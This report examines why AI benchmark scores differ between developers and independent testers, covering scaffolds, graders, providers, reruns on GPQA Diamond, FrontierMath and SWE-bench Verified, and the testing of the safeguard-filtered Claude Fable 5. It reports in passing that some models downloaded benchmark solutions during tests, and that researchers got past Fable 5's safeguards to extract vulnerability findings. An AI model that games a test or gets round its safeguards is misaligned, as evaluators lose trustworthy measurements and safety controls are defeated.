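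They found some exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, probably because OpenCode did not let the model continue when some of its responses hit an output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs. That was the largest gap in 21 comparisons, and it came from only 45 tasks, so the true gap is probably smaller.

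Bjarnason and colleagues measured a much larger effect, and they ran each combination of model and scaffold ten times, which rules out chance. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves, but only 34.9% in another scaffold, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, scored three points higher there than in nano-agent.

The fit between a model and its scaffold probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and Han used recent models and polished, widely used products, while an unfamiliar or badly connected scaffold can greatly lower a score. They cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An outsider who swaps one popular scaffold for another may therefore change the score little, but one who writes a new scaffold should first check that it works with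 the model. Testers also change their own scaffolds over time, as Epoch AI did in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Scaffolds differ more in token use than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The scores differed by at most eight points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Under a tight token budget, the scaffold that uses more tokens would run out first, which could turn the small gap in scores into a large one.

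The choice of scaffold can also change the ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures the agreement between model rankings produced with different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain.

Internet access during a test can invalidate the result. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, whose websites also contain the solutions. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the solution in 71% of their attempts. The researchers threw those runs away and blocked internet access to everything except the model.

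### Prompts and model providers

Prompts used to affect scores a lot, even on multiple-choice tests. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) collected 37 cases in which two ways of running or scoring a test gave different results. In one case, LLaMA 65B's two published MMLU scores were 14.9 points apart, which they attribute to prompts and to how the test code extracted answers. On the same benchmark, the best and worst prompts for the early Mistral and Mixtral models gave scores up to 24.6 points apart.

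Epoch AI found a smaller effect with a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Popular test programs use different prompts for GPQA Diamond, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5 or 1.0. When the researchers tried several combinations of these prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one setup varied by about as much. An undisclosed prompt is probably a minor problem for a modern reasoning model on a simple question-and-answer test. It matters more in agent tests, where the prompt also includes instructions for using tools.

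Many companies run copies of the same open-weight model and sell access to it. Epoch AI compared these providers by running several open models on GPQA Diamond, averaging four runs for each provider. The scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, and some had lower token limits than they advertised. On Amazon's service, gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning-effort levels because the service did not receive the setting from OpenRouter, the intermediary Epoch AI used. A tester unaware of this problem would have recorded three different settings.

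Epoch AI's method made the providers look worse than they would in its normal testing, because it counted a question as wrong if the provider still returned an error after three retries. Epoch AI usually fixes such errors before publishing a score. Providers had more trouble with newly released models, which outsiders most want to test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index to track the same problem.

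The format in which test code sends its requests can also affect a score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point gap on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, between its own format and the standard one that most providers accept. OpenAI reported gains of up to three points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own formats, but an outsider who gets an unexpectedly low score should check the request format early.

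### Graders

Masters and colleagues measured the effect of grading alone by rescoring the models' saved answers under different rules. Scores changed little on simple tests, by at most 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on GPQA. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, four graders gave scores up to 4.2 points apart and disagreed about 274 of 5,064 answers.

The effects were larger for longer tasks. On tau-bench, one grader checks the final state of a database, while others check the model's individual actions. The choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the same submissions scored 34.2% if success meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. The answer format can also change a score, as it did on the virology test where o3 and o1 tied.

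A score also depends on how testers count attempts that produce no answer. In two sets of results for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, one scaffold submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other submitted none for four. The second scaffold leads by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures, and by 13.3 if they are excluded. Masters and colleagues examined 50 public collections of code for training and testing models, and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped attempts next to the score.

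A language model used as a grader may give different verdicts on the same answer. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models grade the same answers ten times, with the temperature set to 0 and each model's version fixed. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, to 9.7%. Ayyagari ran all four on Google's cloud service, so it is unclear how much of the instability comes from the models and how much from the computers running them.

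These reversals often average out over a whole benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, yet ranked the same models highest in all ten runs. But with the two Claude Sonnet graders, the top three or top five models differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Switching graders had a larger effect than running the same one again. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet graders disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs. On MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale, scores differed by about two points depending on the grader. A developer therefore removes more uncertainty by naming its grader than by repeating the grading ten times without naming it.

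### Ranking the settings

The table ranks each setting by its largest effect in the experiments above, in percentage points. The last column gives a smaller effect of the same setting in another test.

| Setting changed | Largest effect | Model and benchmark | Date | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 40.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, MathArena Apex 2025 | September 2026 | Almost none (same model, GPQA Diamond) |
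| Scaffold | 28.6 | Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 2.0 or less (Claude Opus 5.5, SWE-bench Verified) |
| Request format | 23 | MiniMax model, tau-bench | Undated | Up to 3 (OpenAI model, SWE-bench Verified) |
| Grading rule | 20.9 | Saved submissions, MLE-Bench | May 2026 | 0.6 (saved answers, HumanEval) |
| Temperature | 15.2 | DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 0.3 (Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified) |
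| Token budget | 11.9 | Average of six models, Humanity's Last Exam | June 2026 | 0.3 (same models, SWE-Bench Pro) |
| Memory and processing power | 6 | Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2026 | 1.5 (SWE-bench) |
| Prompt and temperature together | 6, within chance | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | Undated | – |
| Nothing (ten identical runs) | 6.0 | One of three models, SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 2.2 (same study) |

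The order is only a rough guide because it depends on how far each researcher moved the setting. An outsider who guesses the reasoning effort may be off by one level rather than the whole range. Large effects are also more likely to get published. The last column matters as much as the ranking. It shows that almost every setting made little difference to some model or benchmark, so a developer can't tell which details are safe to leave out without running the experiment.

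The five American companies disclose reasoning effort, the setting at the top of the table, relatively well. But SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 omits token limits and sampling settings such as temperature. In these experiments, temperature moved scores by up to 15 points and the token budget moved them by about 12 points on average. Someone who reruns Grok's tests and guesses either setting wrong could therefore miss the published score by far more than chance would explain.

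## Independent reruns of published benchmark scores

An outsider who reruns a developer's benchmark test has to choose a value for every setting the developer did not report. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI each test dozens of models, so they have standing rules for these choices. Most of the rules are meant for comparing models with each other, and a test that follows them seldom replicates the developer's own.

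### How three testers rerun a benchmark

Testers usually get access to a model as a customer would, by sending requests over the internet to the developer or to another company that hosts the model. Epoch AI therefore has no results of its own for models that developers use only internally. A company could give a tester's account better service than its ordinary customers get. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis checks for such manipulation in its speed tests by registering a second, anonymous account when its main one is not anonymous.

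Private questions make it harder to get access to a model for testing, because whoever hosts the model can read them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says the organization protected its problems by running DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's service, Fireworks. On public benchmarks, the model did equally well on Fireworks and on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems from the main set, retrying each one until it ran without an error.

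The tester then chooses the prompt and the settings. On GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, Epoch AI gives every model the same instructions and no worked examples, and uses each model's default temperature. Vals AI also keeps the provider's defaults when it runs SWE-bench Verified, except that it sets the token limit to the maximum. Testers usually list each level of reasoning effort as a separate entry. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at medium, high and xhigh, and Artificial Analysis includes the level in the entry's name.

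The number of runs depends mostly on cost. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's main index. The company runs two of them five times each, another three of them three times each, and the other four once. Three of those four have between 657 and 3,000 questions, so a single run is fairly precise. The fourth has 91 long office tasks and makes up 15% of the index.

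Vals AI publishes standard errors with its scores but calculates them in two ways. It uses the spread of scores across questions for benchmarks it runs once, and the spread across runs for benchmarks it runs several times. The second kind will usually be smaller because it leaves out the variation that comes from which questions happened to be on the test. A reader who compares standard errors from two Vals AI benchmarks may therefore be comparing different quantities.

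Outside evaluators grade answers in different ways. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's program gives no credit unless the model writes its choice in the form "Answer: B". Three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not follow this format. Artificial Analysis uses a language model to check whether a free-text answer matches the key, and sends answers for one science benchmark to the benchmark makers' official grading server. Vals AI uses both strict checks and language models that follow a scoring guide.

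Epoch AI publishes the most about individual runs. For most of the benchmarks it runs, anyone who passes a CAPTCHA can read every exchange with the model, the token counts and the grade for each answer. The exceptions are MATH Level 5, because of a copyright question, and FrontierMath, for which it shows only the public problems. Artificial Analysis publishes prompts and grading instructions for many tests, but private test sets account for 60% of the weight in its index. Vals AI has released much of its testing software, according to its *About Vals*, but keeps the test questions for its own benchmarks secret. Keeping questions secret guards against contamination but prevents anyone else from rerunning the same tests.

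Readers then have to rely on the tester's independence, and all three have ties to developers. Epoch AI gets most of its funding from philanthropic grants and donations. However, its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath. Epoch AI signed no secrecy agreement and published a low score of 2% on the hardest tier.

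The other two are businesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertises custom benchmarking and paid reports, and says leading AI companies trust its work. Vals AI licenses sets of private questions to companies for internal testing, and offers statistical evidence that results on them track results on the secret test. These sets would also be good practice for the secret test. Sacra's *Vals AI* puts the company's total funding at $45 million, most of it from an August 2026 round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, by 8VC, another investor, says AI labs use Vals AI's service.

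No tester can rerun every benchmark. Epoch AI combines results from 59 benchmarks in an overall index of capabilities. It runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on the developers' own scores for the other 14.

### One setup for every model

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, Vals AI gives models only a command line and runs nearly all of them in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. CAIS also uses a common scaffold, Terminus-2, for the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Vals AI concedes that a better scaffold may exist for any given model, but it wants to compare models rather than scaffolds.

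Testers can instead rebuild each developer's setup. This is the only way to check whether the published score is right, but it requires details that developers tend to omit. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* adds that a tester who customizes the scaffold for each model may tune the scaffold to the benchmark. Epoch AI's researchers consider a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but think that finding the limits of what a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code.

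However, models sometimes score lower in their developer's own product. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. Both models also worked much longer in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes per problem there and less than two in Codex, so the products may have run the models at lower effort or stopped sooner.

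*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online essay, proposes that an outside auditor run each benchmark with both the company's setup and a standard one, and publish both scores. This would double the cost, but readers could see how much of a score depends on the company's setup.

### Close agreement on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight models from eight developers. It picked the best model it had tested from each developer, among those released between 2023 and 2025.

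| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
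| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each gap by its standard error and used 1.96 as the threshold for statistical significance. No gap was larger than one standard error. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores on this benchmark.

The reruns did agree with the published scores, but the test was lenient. Two scores counted as different only if they were at least about four to six points apart, because the standard errors included variation from the choice of questions, even though the developers and the rerunners used the same questions. A developer could have gained two or three points from a better prompt, and the scores would still have counted as matching.

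The gaps also slightly favor the developers. Of the seven that reported their own scores, six got a higher number than Epoch AI did, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. Mistral is not included because it had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the seven would favor the developers about one time in 16. Developers may test their models under somewhat better conditions, but a one-point advantage would rarely mislead anyone.

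The table covers only one model per developer, so it leaves out at least one large exception. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three percentage points. Epoch attributes the gap to a difference in settings but couldn't identify which one, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

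GPQA Diamond is among the easiest benchmarks to repeat. Each question comes with four fixed answers, and the model needs no tools, scaffold or software environment. A tester mainly has to choose the instructions and the sampling settings, and can run the test many times because it is short. Close agreement between published and rerun scores on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that results from agent tests can be repeated as closely, because those tests have many more parts to set up.

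Agreement also doesn't rule out contamination. A model that had memorized the answers would score equally well for its developer and for Epoch AI, because both use the same questions.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known mismatch concerns FrontierMath. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that every model on the market scored less than 2%, while o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana. Fortune (2025) also put o3's score in that demonstration at slightly over 25%. Epoch AI published a score of about 10% on April 18, 2025, days after OpenAI released o3 to the public (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

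The two tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing and different sets of questions, and probably different scaffolds too.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview and was tuned for chat and other products. It also confirmed that users could not get as much computing as the preview had used. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the two models on the organization's own ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview had scored 76% with a limited amount of computing and 88% with much more, while the public o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. Some of that gap may come from training, since OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

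The scaffold is harder to assess because Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests. In Epoch AI's scaffold, a model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The limit was 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025 and is now a million. Raising it lifted GPT-5's score at medium effort by only four points, so a higher limit alone probably wouldn't have taken o3 from 10% to 25%. "Aggressive" computing could also mean many separate attempts at each problem, followed by a vote on the answer.

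The change of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI's result may have come from the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch AI used 290 private problems from February 2025. A score above 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved at least 46, while 10% of 290 is 29. Suppose all the older problems stayed in the benchmark except for ten that became public, and o3 had solved all ten. The new set would then have contained at least 36 problems that o3 had already solved. To score 29, o3 would have had to miss at least seven of those and all of the roughly 120 new ones.

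OpenAI's own figures are the best clue to why its score for o3 was higher than Epoch AI's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's December announcement of o3 gave two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The lower score matches what Epoch AI later measured. If both of OpenAI's scores came from the same model and the same problems, differences in the computing budget and in how OpenAI combined attempts were enough to produce a gap of this size.

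OpenAI's smaller o3-mini also had two very different scores. Glazer gives Epoch AI's result at high effort as 11%, while *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay, cites OpenAI's score of 32% with tools. Glazer did not know what the higher scores meant, and was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance.

The 25% was therefore probably an accurate result that customers couldn't obtain. Glazer told The Decoder that he believed OpenAI's report, but Epoch AI could not vouch for it without testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. The comparison with rivals is easier to criticize because Epoch AI, which produced their scores of less than 2%, had not tested them with OpenAI's aggressive settings.

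Later corrections showed that both parties had used a flawed test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organization addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). To use older results from the main set in its index, Epoch AI now treats 57% as the highest possible score. On that basis, the o3 scores of 10% and 25% become about 18% and 44%. The ratio between them stays the same, but neither original percentage was a good measure of how many problems without errors the model could solve.

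### SWE-bench Verified

On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI replaced the scaffold, software environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified test and reran the most important models. Performance improved "significantly", according to its changelog, which gives no before-and-after figures. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from the new setup. Because Epoch AI made all three changes at once, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Before the update, someone who saw a developer report a higher score than Epoch AI's might have suspected the developer of exaggerating, even though part of the gap came from Epoch AI's setup.

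The new setup gives a model a command line and two tools for editing files, and shows it after each turn how many tokens it has left. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history of each software project, because that history contains the human solution. It also tells the model not to change the tests. Otherwise a model might rename a function for good reasons and fail because the official tests use the old name.

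Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. Developers have also left out problems, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477. Such omissions usually have little effect on the score. Leaving out the same 16 problems as Epoch AI would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

For a wider comparison, the table pairs Vals AI's results with the six highest developer-reported scores listed by There's An AI For That, a website that collects benchmark results.

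| Model | Developer's score (%) | Vals AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4 | 68.8 | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 |

All six developers' scores are higher, by more than five points on average, compared with about one point on GPQA Diamond. Picking the highest published scores exaggerates the difference a little, because lucky runs are more likely to be picked. But chance can't explain the gap for Qwen 3.7 Max, which is more than four times the standard error of about 2.7 points that even the generous binomial formula gives for the difference between two single runs on 500 problems.

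The website lists the Qwen score, from May 2026, as a test of an agent without worked examples. Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent with the provider's default settings and the highest possible token limit. An unsuitable scaffold could produce a gap of this size, since Devstral-2 lost almost 29 points when researchers switched it from one scaffold to another.

For newer models, either the company's score or the independent one is often missing. Vals AI measured 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in mini-SWE-agent, but OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Both scores are available for Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic reported 52.3% and the public leaderboard lists 51.8%, a difference of a third of one task out of 66. Scores for agents can therefore match closely, at least when the benchmark's makers have fixed most of the setup.

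OpenAI explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after Epoch AI's update. It had audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test, for instance, required a function name that was not in the problem description. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

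The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The evidence also counted against OpenAI's own model, which had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Retiring the benchmark may still have suited OpenAI, because Anthropic held the highest published score at the time.

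Vals AI's later results add to these doubts. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible, unless someone has since repaired their tests. The model may remember the solutions, or it may have become very good at guessing what hidden tests require. Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had become too high to distinguish them.

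An independent rerun can't solve this problem. Even if any careful tester would get Vals AI's 97.0%, the score may still be weak evidence of how well the model repairs unfamiliar software.

### Finding the cause of a gap

Mismatches are common. In the Every Eval Ever database, 51.9% of comparable groups contained scores that differed by more than five points. Ordinary users encounter them too. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Only 12 concerned benchmarks, but about half of those involved trouble reproducing a reported score.

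One user got 66.64 with a popular testing program, compared with a reported score of 68.4. Another tested the model Fuyu-8B on questions about images using a made-up prompt, got 20.2, and asked for the original script. The first gap may be due to chance, and the second user could not know whether the prompt caused the difference. About six threads are too few to estimate how often users fail, and people whose reruns succeed have less reason to post. Many other users never get as far as running a benchmark. Liu and colleagues counted 137 threads about access and licensing.

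An evaluator trying to explain why a rerun score differs from the published one can start with the easiest checks, first repeating the run a few times to see whether the gap is larger than the usual variation, and then counting the failed requests. When Epoch AI first ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of the 290 problems still returned errors after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 10%. It would have scored 17% if it had solved all 21, and about 11% if it had solved them at the same rate as the others.

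Excluding unanswered tasks can distort a score. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. If the missing answers count as wrong, its score is 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be easier.

The next check is whether the tester reached the right model. For open-weight models, Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own service as a reference, since other hosts may cut answers short or lose settings. Running a benchmark with a well-established score, such as GPQA Diamond, helps show whether the connection works. If that score comes out right, the tester can match the task subset, then the scaffold, then the token budget. Changing them all at once may close the gap with the published score without revealing what caused it, as Epoch AI's update of SWE-bench Verified shows.

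Graders can make mistakes, so grades are worth checking against the models' actual answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct solutions to one of the hardest FrontierMath problems. After the correction, five entries for GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2 each gained one correct answer, which added about two percentage points to their scores on the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. Epoch AI had saved the old answers, so it could regrade them without running the models again.

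If a gap remains after these checks, the tester needs the developer's settings or, better, the model answers it saved. Regrading those answers would show whether the scores differ because the model wrote different answers or only because the two sides graded them differently. A mismatch alone does not show that the developer misreported its score. To show that, an outsider would need to match the model version and every important setting and still find a gap too large to be due to chance, or find that the developer's own records contradict its claim.

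An AI company can also mislead readers with an accurate score. BusinessGhana reports that in April 2025, Meta admitted to promoting benchmark scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers. A rerun of the public version could have exposed the mismatch, but only Meta could confirm which model it had tested.

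## Attempts to test models that are filtered, restricted or withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguard classifiers that passed some requests to a weaker model, so testers had to find out which model had answered. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days later, and nobody outside the company could test it for nearly three weeks.

### How another model came to answer the questions

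Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and advanced AI development. They also screen for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

According to Anthropic's June card, what happened to a flagged request depended on how the user reached the model. In the web, desktop and phone apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user about the switch. Programs using Anthropic's main programming interface got a refusal by default, along with a category for the reason. A tester could retry the question on another model or turn on automatic fallback to Opus 4.8, in which case the response would record the fallback.

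*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that some other Anthropic products, including Claude Code, always used the fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

Anthropic originally said that its safeguard for AI development would not be visible to users (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, steering its internal activity or slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the release, the company switched to an ordinary fallback.

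### Three ways to score a refusal

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with the fallback on, and counted every answer regardless of which model wrote it. Fable 5 came first on the company's main index with a score of 64.9. The fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had reported fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average, but science questions make up a larger share of the index than of ordinary use. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on only 2% of tasks.

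Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8, but 9% of the questions were refused and passed to Opus 4.8 to answer. If Opus 4.8 got about 46% of those right, roughly its usual rate, it added about four points to Fable 5's score. Counting the refusals as failures would then lower that score to about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic later reported that Fable 5 scored 57.8% on the same benchmark without tools, compared with 53% in the Artificial Analysis test. The fallback probably explains little of this gap. If Fable 5 had answered the diverted questions itself and got 58% of them right, its score in that test would have risen by only about one point. Ordinary differences in test setup probably explain the rest.

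Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. For the first, it turned on the fallback because the model refused so often, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity, where *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the refusal rate as nearly 100%. For the second, it counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

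The GPQA score of 55.56% is 110 of the 198 questions, and 93.18% is between 184 and 185. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 75 of the correct answers, or 40% of them. Fable 5 answered at most about 124 questions itself and got 110 right. That is at least 89%, much higher than its 94th place would suggest.

The third method was to separate the tasks by which model had done them. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long tasks whose results a program can verify. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and searched the logs for switches to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did by itself, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

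These figures are not quite consistent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If Opus 4.8 had taken over all of those, a simple average would give a combined rate of 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15% of the tasks. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or counted refusals differently.

Each method answers a different question, and the fourth row of the table adds the one that public testers couldn't answer at all.

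| Method | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count the other model's answers | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond | How well does a customer do with the fallback on? |
| Count refusals as failures | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond | How often does Fable 5 itself give a correct answer? |
| Count only tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% on Agents' Last Exam | How capable is Fable 5 on the requests its classifiers allow? |
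| Test without the classifiers | Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5 | How capable is the underlying model? |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is true for biology and hacking, but too strong for coding or office work, where the classifiers seldom intervened. But the tasks a model does without intervention are not a random sample, so a fair comparison has to score the other models on the same tasks, as Agents' Last Exam appears to have done.

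Developers can also mix these methods in a single comparison. A table in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch post for that model, compares it with Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. But according to a footnote, Fable 5 got zero for any task where its safeguards intervened, while an Opus model finished such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point improvement may come from this difference in scoring, and the post doesn't give the number of tasks affected.

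### Private questions and the 30-day rule

Customers who used Fable 5 also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. Anthropic had previously let some organizations use its models with zero data retention, meaning it kept neither. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the 30-day rule to the Fable and Mythos models and to future models of similar ability.

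Anthropic can detect some attacks only by looking at many requests together. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If the company deletes each version immediately, each may look like an isolated mistake. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its data retention rule also helps it study and fix jailbreaks, but admits that the rule causes real problems with customers.

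The rule conflicted with ARC Prize's testing terms. ARC Prize keeps one set of its reasoning puzzles private and requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider before sending the puzzles, so it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored data. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. But reviewers can look at content that an automated system flags as potentially harmful, and Anthropic may keep that content for longer than 30 days. Private benchmark questions about viruses or software vulnerabilities matter most to safety, but they are also among the most likely to be flagged, so they are the least protected.

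ARC Prize eventually got scores for Fable 5, and by November its results page listed the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The page includes the model's release date, but not when ARC Prize ran the tests or what happened to the data. ARC Prize may have used an exemption that Anthropic introduced in September.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls that also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

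The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding because it considered the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them too. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

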